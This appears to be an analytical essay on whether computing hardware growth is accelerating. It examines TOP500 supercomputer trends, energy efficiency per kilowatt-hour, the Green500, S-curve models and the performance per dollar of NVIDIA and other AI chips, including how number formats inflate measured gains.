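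Few real programs suit a supercomputer as well as Linpack does. Strohmaier and colleagues compared the Linpack speed of each year's fastest machine with the speed of the program that won the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific applications. From 1993 to 2014, the winners ran on average at half the Linpack speed, but their speed grew 85 percent a year, against 89 percent for Linpack. So Linpack overstated the machines' speed on scientific applications but did not much distort the growth trend.

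### Growth before and after 2013

The first system to lead the TOP500 list was a CM-5 with 1,024 processors, which ran at 59.7 gigaflops (59.7 billion operations per second), according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. The leader in November 2026 was LineShine, a Chinese machine. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026) gives its speed as 2.198 exaflops ($2.198 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second), about 37 million times that of the CM-5.

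Between June 1993 and June 2003, the speeds of the top- and bottom-ranked machines on the list both grew about 90 percent a year, doubling every 13 months. The table continues from June 2003, using the published figures for that month, November 2013 and November 2026.

| Series | Growth per year, 2003–2013 | Doubling time | Growth per year, 2013–2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine | 93% | 1.1 years | 38% | 2.2 years |
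| 500th machine | 81% | 1.2 years | 28% | 2.8 years |
| Sum of all 500 | 87% | 1.1 years | 40% | 2.1 years |

Performance growth slowed first for the last-ranked machine on the TOP500 list. TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) gives that machine's growth as 90 percent a year from 1994 to 2008 and 55 percent after that. The list's average kept its old pace until 2013 because a few very large new machines made up for slower growth further down. Horst Simon, one of the list's editors, told TOP500 (2015) that he became convinced in 2012 that performance growth was slowing, and that the list was becoming more top-heavy by a measure of inequality.

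*Green HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2024) also places the break in the second half of 2013. It gives growth factors over four-year periods, which the next table converts to doubling times. The last column extends the paper's figures to the November 2026 list.

| Doubling time | 2010–2014 | 2014–2018 | 2018–2022 | 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine | 1.1 years | 1.9 years | 1.4 years | 4.0 years |
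| Sum of all 500 | 1.4 years | 1.8 years | 2.2 years | 2.0 years |

The fastest machine sped up again between 2018 and 2022, and a curve fitted to 2014–2022 alone would have shown acceleration. But Benhari and colleagues found that the average electricity consumption of the top five machines, almost constant until 2018, had doubled by 2022. The top five became 5.3 times as fast over those four years but only about 2.6 times as fast per watt.

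Their main figure, an average doubling time of 1.87 years for Linpack speed, is harder to accept. That is slightly faster than a two-year Moore's law, and at that pace the fastest machine would have improved about 80,000-fold from June 1993 to November 2023, when Frontier, an American machine, led the list with 1.194 exaflops. It actually improved 20-million-fold, with a doubling time of 1.25 years. Even the speed of the 500th machine, the slowest-growing series, doubled every 1.5 years from 1993 to 2026. The 1.87 years is close to the pace since 2013 and matches the doubling time of speed per processor in Strohmaier and colleagues' data. Using it as the long-run average for whole machines would be wrong and would hide the break in the trend.

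### Faster chips and larger machines

A supercomputer can get faster because its chips improve or because its builders use more of them. Strohmaier and colleagues separated the two by counting sockets, each of which holds one processor with one or more cores. They looked only at new machines without graphics chips or other special processors. Speed per socket grew 45 percent a year throughout, because extra cores made up for cores that had stopped getting faster. The number of sockets per machine grew 29 percent a year until 2008 and 7 percent a year after that.

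Multiplying the growth in processor speed by the growth in the number of processors gives 87 percent a year before 2008, close to the 91 percent they found for the list, and 55 percent a year afterward. Over 11 years at the earlier rates, faster processors multiply speed 60-fold and extra processors multiply it another 16-fold, for a total of about 1,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the extra processors supplied about 40 percent of the growth before 2008. Speeds on the list doubled about every 13 months in that period, but processor speed took nearly 23 months to double, so reading the list as a record of chip progress would overstate how fast chips improved.

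The leading machines show the same change. TOP500's *Highlights* (2013) describes Tianhe-2, the Chinese machine that led the list at the time, as having 16,000 nodes with five chips each, or 80,000 chips in total. LineShine's core count implies about 45,000 processors.

| Machine | Processors | Speed per processor |
|---|---|---|
| CM-5, 1993 | 1,024 | 58 megaflops |
| Tianhe-2, 2013 | 80,000 | 420 gigaflops |
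| LineShine, 2026 | 45,360 | 48,000 gigaflops |

From 1993 to 2013, speed per processor grew 55 percent a year and the number of processors grew 24 percent a year. From 2013 to 2026, speed per processor grew 44 percent a year and the number of processors fell. By this count, nearly four-fifths of the slowdown in the top machine's speed growth came from builders no longer adding processors. These figures compare only three machines, and "processor" means something different for each. LineShine uses about 930 watts per processor and Tianhe-2 about 220, so the modern processor does more partly because it is bigger and uses more power. Per watt, LineShine is 27 times as fast as Tianhe-2, a doubling every 2.7 years, and it uses 2.4 times as much power in total.

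The number of chips per machine probably stalled partly because of cost. Benhari and colleagues note that by about 2008, running a supercomputer cost more than buying and maintaining it. They also cite a study that attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. That explanation can be reconciled with the steady speed per socket that Strohmaier and colleagues report, because if each new chip no longer does the same work for much less power, a machine with more chips quickly becomes too expensive to run.

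A second reason is that processors have to work together. Végh (2017), in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers*, writes the share of peak speed that $k$ processors can reach as

$$E = \frac{1}{k(1-\alpha)+\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the work that they can do in parallel. An early Cray with 16 processors reached 69 percent of its peak although 3 percent of its work was effectively sequential. LineShine reached about 80 percent of its peak on Linpack, according to TOP500 (2026). With nearly 13.8 million cores, this requires a sequential share of less than one part in 50 million. Builders who want to double the number of cores at the same efficiency have to halve that share again.

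TOP500 does not record what machines cost, so nobody can separate out spending in the same way or turn the list into a price-performance series. Strohmaier and colleagues say that users often ask for cost data, but that a consistent definition of cost would be hard to write. The leading machine of 2013 had 78 times as many processors as that of 1993, so buyers paid more unless the price per processor fell by the same factor. How much more is unknown.

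### Machines that never enter the list

Defenders of accelerating growth can reply that the biggest machines are now missing from the TOP500 list. Until 2012, about 190 of the 500 machines were new in each edition, but in November 2026 only 27 were, the fewest ever. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that TOP500 attributes this to AI companies buying up the hardware, not to slowing technology. Operators of AI data centres rarely submit results.

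The missing machines do not appear to restore the old trend. If the fastest machine's speed had kept growing at its 1993–2013 rate, it would have reached 156 exaflops by November 2026, 71 times LineShine's speed. The two largest AI sites that Epoch AI tracks, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate in Abilene, together have the equivalent of 2.1 million H100 chips. At the H100's rating of 67 trillion operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic, that is 142 exaflops. This combined peak speed is slightly below what the old trend required of one machine in 64-bit Linpack, even though it is for 32-bit arithmetic and ignores losses from coordinating the chips. The conversion also overstates the sites' 32-bit speed, because Epoch AI's equivalents reflect AI performance, which has grown faster. These sites are so fast mainly because companies spent enormous sums on chips.

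### Sparse problems and shorter numbers

Linpack's critics often prefer the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG). It solves a sparse system of equations, in which each equation involves only a few unknowns, as in a simulation where each point interacts only with its neighbours. The processors do little arithmetic for each number they fetch from memory, so they spend most of their time waiting for data.

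TOP500 (2026) reports that LineShine reaches 22.00 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) on HPCG, which is 1 percent of its Linpack speed. Machines also rank differently on the two benchmarks. In TOP500's *HPCG* (2025), the American machine El Capitan led with 17.41 petaflops, only 9 percent ahead of Fugaku, a Japanese machine from 2020 that was seventh on Linpack.

The choice of benchmark affects measured growth less consistently than it affects measured speed. According to Benhari and colleagues, the best HPCG score rose 5.5-fold from 2018 to 2022, while the best Linpack score rose 7.7-fold. But scores across the whole list rose 5.0-fold on HPCG and only 3.4-fold on Linpack. The gap is clearer on Graph500, which ranks machines by how fast they search large networks, a task that also depends mostly on moving data. The top Graph500 score rose 4.3-fold from 2014 to 2022, against 33-fold for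 Linpack. Graph500 speed doubled every 3.8 years, so the recent slowdown is worse when measured on data-heavy work.

Switching to lower-precision arithmetic makes the slowdown look milder. The HPL-MxP benchmark solves the same kind of dense system as Linpack, but does most of the arithmetic in low precision and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. LineShine runs 3.6 times faster this way, at 7.92 exaflops, but ranks only fourth because machines with accelerators gain more. Comparing Tianhe-2's 64-bit speed in 2013 with LineShine's mixed-precision speed in 2026 would give a doubling every 1.7 years, while comparing their 64-bit speeds gives 2.2 years. Even the 1.7-year doubling is slower than the 13-month doubling of the earlier years.

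### Computations per kilowatt-hour

Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time*, divided each computer's speed at full load by the power it used at that load. They took most of the speeds from Nordhaus, so any flaw in his performance measure carries over to their efficiency figures. They accepted only measured power, because the rating printed on a power supply is often two or three times what the computer uses. This left 76 machines, from ENIAC to the laptops of 2009.

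A straight line fitted to the logarithm of computations per kilowatt-hour gives a doubling every 1.57 years and explains 98 percent of the variation. The doubling time was 1.49 years for personal computers from 1981 to 2009 and 1.35 years for the vacuum-tube machines of 1946 to 1958, though the vacuum-tube estimate rests on ten computers and has a confidence interval of 0.9 to 2.4 years. Efficiency therefore grew, if anything, faster in the earliest period than in the latest. On a curve shaped like Kurzweil's, the doubling time would have halved between 1946 and 2009.

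Energy efficiency jumped when computers moved from tubes to transistors. Around 1960, the most efficient computers on sale did about 100 times as many computations per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient. Efficiency then improved more slowly while manufacturers built computers from separate transistors, and sped up again with microprocessors. Nordhaus's series has a similar slow period, as we would expect because the two datasets use the same speeds.

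These trends had probably already ended by 2009, when Koomey and colleagues saw every reason to expect them to last another five to ten years. In Electronic Design in 2016, Koomey and Sam Naffziger, an engineer at the chip maker AMD, put the doubling time at about 1.6 years up to 2000 and about 2.6 years after that. They attributed the slowdown to the physical limits on shrinking transistors. For servers between 2009 and 2016, they found a doubling every 2.9 years.

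The 2009 fit could easily miss nine years of slower growth. By 2009, the difference between the two doubling times adds up to a factor of about five, while a typical computer in the data lay a factor of 3.4 above or below the fitted line. With that much scatter, a good fit over six decades is weak evidence about growth in the most recent decade.

Koomey and Naffziger also proposed a measure on which the slowdown disappears. Because most computers are idle nearly all the time, they divided computing capability by average power in normal use. On this measure, the efficiency of AMD's laptops doubled every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016, because engineers had learned to switch off idle parts of the chip. The savings are real for laptop users, but they are limited because idle power cannot fall below zero, and Koomey and Naffziger expected these gains to meet the same limits eventually. Supercomputers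 and AI data centres benefit much less because they run near full load.

### The Green500 and AI chips

The Green500 ranks machines on the TOP500 list by Linpack operations per second per watt. Benhari and colleagues report that the best score rose from 4.5 gigaflops per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 in 2023. That is a doubling every 2.6 years, the same as Koomey and Naffziger's figure for the period after 2000. In *Our article, "Efficiency's brief reprieve"*, Koomey (2015) correctly predicted from AMD's plans that a doubling time of 2.7 years would continue through 2020.

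The largest machines have improved at a similar pace. In November 2013, the most efficient machine in the top ten, Switzerland's Piz Daint, delivered 2.7 gigaflops per watt. In November 2026, the most efficient of the five exascale machines, Germany's JUPITER Booster, delivered 63. This implies a doubling every 2.9 years. The ten most efficient machines and their order had not changed since June.

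Benhari and colleagues found that improvement sped up in the years before 2023. They attribute this to machines that combine processors with accelerators, which they found to be about ten times as efficient as machines without them. That gain fades once most machines have switched, as with the switch to graphics chips in Coyle and Hampton's index. In November 2026, 58 percent of the list had accelerators. The advantage of accelerators in 64-bit arithmetic may also be shrinking, since LineShine has none and reaches 52 gigaflops per watt, close to El Capitan's 61.

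The Green500 understates progress for AI because chip designers have put most of their effort into shorter number formats. In the same 16-bit format, the H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100 of two years earlier, but it draws up to 700 watts against the A100's 400. Its speed per watt is therefore 1.8 times as high, a doubling about every two years. Comparing the H100's 8-bit speed with the A100's 16-bit speed gives a 3.7-fold gain per watt, a doubling every year. Depending on the formats compared, the same two chips can show either a modest improvement on the Green500 trend or a return to the fastest growth on record.

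Koomey and colleagues cite Richard Feynman's 1985 estimate that computers could in theory become 100 billion times as efficient as they were then. By 2009, computers had improved by a factor of about 40,000. At one doubling every 2.6 years, the remaining improvement would take about 55 years from 2009. If doubling times shrank, the trend would reach the limit, and have to end, much sooner.

### Chains of S-curves

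*Exponential Laws of Computing Growth*, a 2017 article by the computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis, proposes an explanation for long exponential trends that does not need acceleration. It argues that chips must get better, computer systems must be able to use them, and users must adopt the systems. If one of these three levels stops improving, it holds back the other two.

At each level, a technology grows along an S-curve. The usual formula for one, where $K$ is the ceiling and $t_0$ the midpoint, is

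$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

and the growth rate at any time is $r(1-y/K)$. Early on, $y$ is tiny compared with $K$ and growth looks like an exponential at rate $r$. At the midpoint the rate has halved, and near the ceiling it approaches zero. Végh's summary is that Denning and Lewis find an S-curve a better description of Moore's law than an endless exponential. His example is the switch from single processors to multiple cores.

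Long exponential growth then requires a chain of such curves, with industry moving to a new technology before the old one's curve flattens. If each new ceiling is 100 times as high as the last and a new technology arrives every ten years, the series grows 100-fold per decade, doubling every 1.5 years with some fluctuation around the trend. If new technologies arrive only every 17 years, the doubling time is 2.6 years. Super-exponential growth would require the ratio between successive ceilings to keep rising or the intervals between technologies to keep shrinking, and the S-curve itself causes neither.

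A chain of S-curves describes both series in this section better than the upper envelope of straight lines, because a chain can slow down whenever a successor technology is late, whereas a takeover in the envelope can only raise the growth rate. On the TOP500 list, growth in the number of processors flattened while speed per processor kept rising, so progress at the system level fell behind progress at the chip level.

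The theory's weakness is its flexibility. Each S-curve has its own ceiling, midpoint and steepness, so a long enough chain of them can fit almost any history, as can a broken line whose breaks are chosen after the fact. Denning and Lewis expected exponential growth to continue for decades, but that depends on when the next technology arrives, which the existing curves don't show.

### Fits made before 2005 or 2013

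A plain exponential predicted supercomputer speed well for a while. In 2003, Strohmaier's *TOP500 List's Twice-Yearly Snapshots of World's Fastest Supercomputers Develop Into Big Picture* fitted constant growth rates and predicted the first 100-teraflop machine by 2005 and the first petaflop machine towards the end of the decade. These predictions were slightly too cautious, as the leader had 281 teraflops in November 2005 and passed one petaflop in 2008. Over a longer period the same method fails badly. The next table extends the average growth rate from 1993 to each data cutoff.

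| Series | Data cutoff | Constant-rate forecast for November 2026 | Actual speed | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine | June 2003 | 115 exaflops | 2.2 exaflops | 52 times |
| Fastest machine | November 2013 | 156 exaflops | 2.2 exaflops | 71 times |
| 500th machine | June 2003 | 830 petaflops | 2.9 petaflops | 290 times |
| 500th machine | November 2013 | 360 petaflops | 2.9 petaflops | 125 times |

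A fit with shrinking doubling times made at either date would have failed, because it would have started from about the same growth rate and then risen above these forecasts. There was also little reason to make such a fit, since the doubling time of the fastest machine hardly changed between the list's first and second decades, and that of the 500th machine grew slightly.

Kurzweil's defenders can point out that his curve is about calculations per dollar, which neither series measures. Halving a chip's price changes neither its speed on the TOP500 list nor its computations per kilowatt-hour. But electricity is part of the cost of computing, and its share grows as chips get cheaper. Even the constant doubling time of 1.57 years, extended from 2009 to 2026, gives an efficiency about 20 times higher than a doubling time of 2.6 years does.

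## Graphics and AI chips measured in different units

AI chips have recently improved faster than general-purpose processors or supercomputers, so if any hardware has returned to accelerating growth, they should have. Published estimates of their growth range from about 30 to 138 percent a year, mainly because some authors measure speed per chip and others speed per dollar, and because some switch to shorter number formats partway through the series.

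### Fitted growth rates since 2006

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, fitted exponentials to 102 NVIDIA data-centre chips, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the Blackwell Ultra B300 of 2025. Flamm, who took part in the dispute over Intel's prices, is a co-author. According to the abstract, speed per chip doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years in 32-bit arithmetic. Release prices rose 14.8 percent a year, so speed per dollar doubled more slowly, every 2.0 years in 16-bit and every 2.5 years in 32-bit. The prices are not adjusted for inflation, which makes the per-dollar gains look slightly too small.

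The table compares these results with Epoch AI's newest estimate, two fits from its 2023 study, and "Huang's law", a rule of thumb named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

| Estimate | Chips and years | Unit | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Graphics chips of all kinds, 2006–2021 | 32-bit speed per dollar | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Chips used for machine learning, 2010–2023 | 32-bit speed per dollar | 39% | 2.1 years |
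| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | 32-bit speed per dollar | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Same | 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Same | 32-bit speed per chip | 51% | 1.67 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Same | 16-bit speed per chip | 62% | 1.43 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025 | Bit-operations per dollar | 49% | 1.7 years |
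| Huang's law | 5 NVIDIA chips, 2016–2024 | Speed per chip in its shortest format | 138% | 0.8 years |

The three estimates for 32-bit speed per dollar nearly agree, although they cover very different chips. A fourth, which Del Sozzo and colleagues cite from the economist Martin Baily and co-authors, puts the fall in the price of 32-bit speed at about 24 percent a year across NVIDIA and AMD chips of every class. That is 32 percent more speed per dollar each year, or a doubling every 2.5 years. All four are single exponentials fitted over a decade or more, so they can't show whether growth sped up within the period. Coyle and Hampton allowed the growth rate to change and found that growth in 32-bit speed per dollar slowed after 2015.

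The two groups do disagree about growth in 16-bit speed. Epoch AI estimates that speed per chip grew 36 percent a year and speed per dollar 30 percent, while Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate 62 and 41 percent. Much of the gap comes from how each group treats Tensor Cores, the matrix circuits that NVIDIA added to its chips in 2017. An ordinary core does one multiply-and-add per clock cycle. The first Tensor Core did 64, enough to multiply two four-by-four matrices of 16-bit numbers and add a third. Epoch AI tracks the two kinds of circuit separately, so its growth rates leave out the jump from one to the other. Del Sozzo and colleagues use whichever circuit is faster, because the two compete for space on the same chip. This is a sensible way to measure what a buyer could get, but it includes the jump in the growth rate.

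The 16-bit series also starts before NVIDIA made 16-bit circuits. For chips released before 2016, it uses the 32-bit speed, since those chips could only emulate 16-bit arithmetic. Ordinary 16-bit circuits in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017 then raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold.

In 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific programs need, NVIDIA's best speed peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. NVIDIA chose this, since the technology allowed AMD's best chip of 2025 to run 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's in 64 bits. The speed at which NVIDIA's chips read their main memory has also improved slowly, doubling about every 3.4 years. Per dollar, it grew only 7.8 percent a year, which doubles it in about nine years. Longterm Wiki's copy of Epoch AI's 2023 study gives a doubling time of about four years for memory and 2.3 years for arithmetic.

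Among these series, energy efficiency best supports the view that progress is accelerating. For the best chip of each year, 16-bit speed per watt doubled every 1.57 years, exactly the rate that Koomey and colleagues found for computers from 1946 to 2009. AI chips have arguably returned to the historical pace, at least for people who can use 16-bit numbers, though the old pace was constant and the new figure includes the tenfold jump of 2016 and 2017.

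### Epoch AI's estimate of 49 percent a year

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate avoids some of these problems by counting bit-operations, so a switch to numbers with fewer bits should not by itself raise a chip's score. The earlier comparison of AI chips with Kurzweil's formula used the same measure.

The other change is in how the chips are weighted. Older fits gave each chip model one point, whether it sold by the hundred or by the million. Epoch AI instead adds up everything that buyers bought in a quarter:

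$$\text{performance per dollar} = \frac{\sum_i \text{units}_i \times \text{bit-operations per second}_i}{\sum_i \text{units}_i \times \text{price}_i}$$

The sum covers 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. In constant 2025 dollars, the result rose from $5.6 \times 10^{11}$ bit-operations per second per dollar in the first quarter of 2023 to $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ in the last quarter of 2025.

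Growth between those two numbers works out to 40 percent a year, since the average rose 2.5-fold in eleven quarters. The published 49 percent comes from a line fitted through all twelve quarters. The average fell a little in 2023 because H100 purchases swelled and cheaper chips made up less of the total. It jumped with the arrival of Blackwell chips, then nearly stopped rising. A least-squares line through an S-shaped series like this is steeper than the line that joins its two ends.

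Short stretches of the series give very different growth rates. Epoch AI finds growth of 6 percent a year up to mid-2024, while a line through the last six quarters gives 97 percent. The rate jumped because one product replaced another, so comparing the two periods would wrongly suggest that the doubling time had fallen from twelve years to one.

The growth rate also depends on how the GB300 is rated. Counting bit-operations should remove the advantage of short formats, but it doesn't for this chip. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the B300, which is the same Blackwell Ultra chip in a different server, does 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations. The 4-bit rate is 3.1 times the 8-bit rate instead of the usual two, so the chip does 1.56 times as many bit-operations per second in 4-bit as in 8-bit.

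Epoch AI appears to use the 4-bit rating, since it reports that a GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, NVIDIA's 2016 data-centre chip. The P100 ran 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Compared with that, the GB300 is 184 times as fast by its 4-bit rating and 118 times as fast by its 8-bit rating. The next table shows Epoch AI's series recalculated with the GB300's 8-bit rating and everything else unchanged.

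| Quarter | Blackwell share of spending | Epoch AI's series, $10^{11}$ per dollar | With the GB300 rated in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Q3 2023 | 0% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Q2 2024 | 0% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Q4 2024 | 20% | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Q2 2025 | 60% | 12.0 | 10.9 |
| Q3 2025 | 72% | 13.9 | 11.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 79% | 14.2 | 11.5 |

The fitted growth rate drops from 49 to 40 percent a year, and the growth rate between the endpoints drops from 40 to 30 percent. In 8-bit arithmetic, the GB300 delivers about 1.5 times the H100's performance per dollar, slightly less than the 1.76 times delivered by the GB200 it followed. Buyers who run their models in 4 bits did get the gain, so Epoch AI's choice is defensible, but the new unit is not neutral between number formats.

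### Why the dashboard went from 37 to 49 percent

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard of growth rates, lists growth in performance per dollar as 49 percent a year. It previously listed 37 percent, a doubling every 2.2 years. The old figure probably came from a trend line through chip models at their release prices, as Epoch AI's earlier per-dollar estimates did. If so, the unit, the sample and the years covered all changed, and the rise from 37 to 49 percent is weak evidence about whether chips are improving faster.

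Other figures also give little evidence of a speed-up. The confidence interval of the new estimate starts at 36 percent, so it includes the old one. Rating the GB300 in 8 bits removes three-quarters of the difference. In Epoch AI's long-run comparison, which uses the new unit, the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did and gives about 37 times the performance per dollar. That is a gain of 49 percent a year over nine years, the same as the rate since 2023. In a constant 16-bit format, the gain per dollar is about 21-fold, or 41 percent a year, which matches the 16-bit rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found over 18 years.

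### How a one-time gain looks like acceleration

Halving a number format raises the rated speed once. Afterwards the chip improves at its old pace from a higher level. How much the step raises a fitted growth rate depends on the length of the window. If a series covers $W$ years and its level jumps by a factor $m$ after a fraction $p$ of that time, a least-squares line through the logarithms becomes steeper by

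$$\Delta = \frac{6p(1-p)\ln m}{W}$$

Suppose a chip line improves 30 percent a year and its speed also doubles once, halfway through the data. An 18-year fit gives growth of 38 percent a year, fairly close to the underlying rate, but a six-year fit gives 55 percent and a three-year fit gives 84 percent. Comparing the three-year fit with the 18-year one would suggest that growth had more than doubled, even though the underlying rate had not changed.

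The position of the step also matters when the fit is a curve instead of a line. A step in the second half of the data bends the curve upward, and a step in the first half bends it downward. A fit that runs up to the present tends to include the latest format change near its end. When the fit is repeated a few years later with newer data, the same step is in the middle and the bend goes away.

A large one-time gain still affects the average growth rate over a long period. For the best NVIDIA chip of each year, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed grew 68.7 percent a year from 2007 to 2025. If the whole tenfold rise of 2016 and 2017 was a one-time gain, it accounts for more than a third of that rate on a logarithmic scale, and the remaining growth is 39 percent a year. This somewhat overstates the effect, because the chips would have improved in those two years anyway.

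Software makers also take time to adopt a new format. Epoch AI found that widespread adoption took three to four years in past cycles, longer than the whole period its new series covers. A chart of peak ratings therefore shows the gain years before most users have it, and a chart of delivered speed would show a gentler slope over a longer time.

### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Huang's law is the clearest case of a trend that combines speeds measured in different number formats. In the version Huang presented in 2024, speed per chip rose about a thousandfold in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second for the P100 to 20,000 trillion for the Blackwell B200. But the P100 figure is for 16-bit operations, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit operations and includes those the chip skips because a number is zero.

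This gain can be split roughly using NVIDIA's published transistor counts. The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon. The B200 has 208 billion on two dies (separate pieces of silicon) with about two and a half times that area in total. Going from 16 bits to 4 should quadruple the rated speed, and counting skipped zeros doubles it again. The B200 therefore does about 2,500 trillion ordinary 16-bit operations per second, 132 times the P100's speed.

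| Source of the gain, 2016–2024 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 16 bits to 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Counting skipped zeros | 2 | 1.0 |
| More silicon per chip | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| More transistors per square millimetre | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| More 16-bit operations per transistor | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| Total | about 1,050 | 10.0 |

Three of the ten doublings come from the way operations are counted. They are of some use to users whose models tolerate 4-bit numbers and contain enough zeros, but NVIDIA's circuits need at least two of every four neighbouring numbers to be zero.

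The largest contributor, more operations per transistor, comes mostly from Tensor Cores and from giving up other features, such as 64-bit circuits. Higher clock speeds contributed a little. Designers can't repeat most of this gain, because once nearly all the arithmetic circuits on a chip do matrix multiplication, few are left to convert.

The number of transistors per chip in this product line doubled every 2.1 years, which seems consistent with Moore's law, but a third of those doublings came from using more silicon. Density alone doubled only every 3.3 years. NVIDIA had reached the largest die that chip factories can print, and from Blackwell onwards it has put two dies in each package. More silicon raises cost as well as speed, which is one reason growth per dollar in the earlier table is so much lower than growth per chip.

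The split is approximate because it relies on peak ratings and treats the factors as independent, although short formats allow designers to fit so many arithmetic circuits on a chip. A finer split would need measurements of how much of each chip the different circuits occupy, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that manufacturers seldom publish these.

The whole speed gain between two chips of the same generation can come from the number format. The B300 has the same number of transistors as the B200 and about the same 8-bit speed, but its 4-bit speed is much higher because NVIDIA gave more of the chip to 4-bit arithmetic.

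### Epoch AI's inference index

Peak operations per second leave out memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run an AI model. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Inference means running a trained model.

The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when an AI model works as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps. Each modelled request has 262,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of earlier text and about 1,000 new ones. The chip has already processed the earlier text and stored the result in memory, but it has to read that result again for every token it writes. The arithmetic per token is small compared with the reading, so a chip with large, fast memory does much better than its arithmetic speed would suggest.

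Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied the index to all AI chips sold so far. Capacity for agent work rose 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit speed rose 2.6-fold. A Russian news report on the result, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90 percent interval of 4.2 to 5.1.

These are totals for all installed chips, so most of the growth comes from companies buying more of them. Epoch AI's dashboard shows that the computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If better performance per dollar accounts for a factor of 1.49, higher spending must account for the remaining factor of 1.7. Better suited hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.8 in the 4.6-fold rise, which is the ratio of the two growth figures.

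This part is another one-time gain. Blackwell chips made up 50 percent of installed peak speed in mid-2026 but 73 percent of agent capacity, so they served 2.7 times as many requests per unit of peak speed as the other chips. If Blackwell chips replaced all the others, with total peak speed unchanged, capacity would rise by another 46 percent and then stop rising.

In a test on real hardware, a GB300 running Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, reached about half the throughput that the index predicts. If every chip falls short by the same proportion, the growth figure is unaffected. But the index does not account for how mature a chip's software is, and software for the newest chips is usually the least mature. If the B300 and GB300, which supply 47 percent of the estimated capacity, reached half their predicted throughput while the other chips matched their predictions, yearly growth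 would be between 3.5-fold and fourfold instead of 4.6-fold. That would still be faster than the growth in peak speed.

The index also depends heavily on the workload. Epoch AI's earlier *Is a compute crunch coming* used another Kimi model and estimated that capacity more than tripled each year. That estimate changed a lot with the length of the input, which was set at 8,000, 25,000 and 128,000 tokens. The newer index uses 262,000 tokens, which favours chips with large memories even more.

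Two snapshots a year apart cannot show whether growth is accelerating, but some details suggest that it will slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the installed total. In Epoch AI's model, capacity per chip rose eightfold from NVIDIA's H200 to the GB300, but rises only 2.2-fold from the GB300 to the VR200, part of the Vera Rubin generation. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports a similar speedup of 95 percent from the GB300 to the VR200 on MLPerf, an industry benchmark that runs real models.

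### One pair of chips, gains from 2 to 80 times

Other benchmarks show much larger gains for the same hardware. Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding-agent sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve while keeping each above a minimum speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports its results for a GB300 system and an H200 system. NVIDIA publishes its own comparison using AgentX, a similar test by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

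| Measure | GB300 relative to H200 |
|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed per chip | 2.3 times |
| Peak bit-operations per chip | 3.5 times |
| Epoch AI's inference index, per chip | 8 times |
| AgentX throughput per megawatt, DeepSeek V4 Pro | up to 15 times |
| Coding agents per megawatt | 24 times |
| Coding agents per chip | 41 times |
| AgentX throughput per megawatt, Kimi K3 | up to 80 times |

The larger figures are probably real for the tasks in question, but they depend on how close the older system comes to failing the test. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so a hypothetical model that fills 500 gigabytes leaves 78 per chip for the agents' stored text. A rack of 72 GB300s, at about 270 gigabytes each, leaves 263 per chip, or 3.4 times as much. If the model fills 1,000 gigabytes, the H200s have 16 left per chip and the GB300s have 256, so the ratio is 16. At 1,128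 gigabytes, the H200s have no memory left for stored text and the ratio becomes infinite, even though the hardware is the same.

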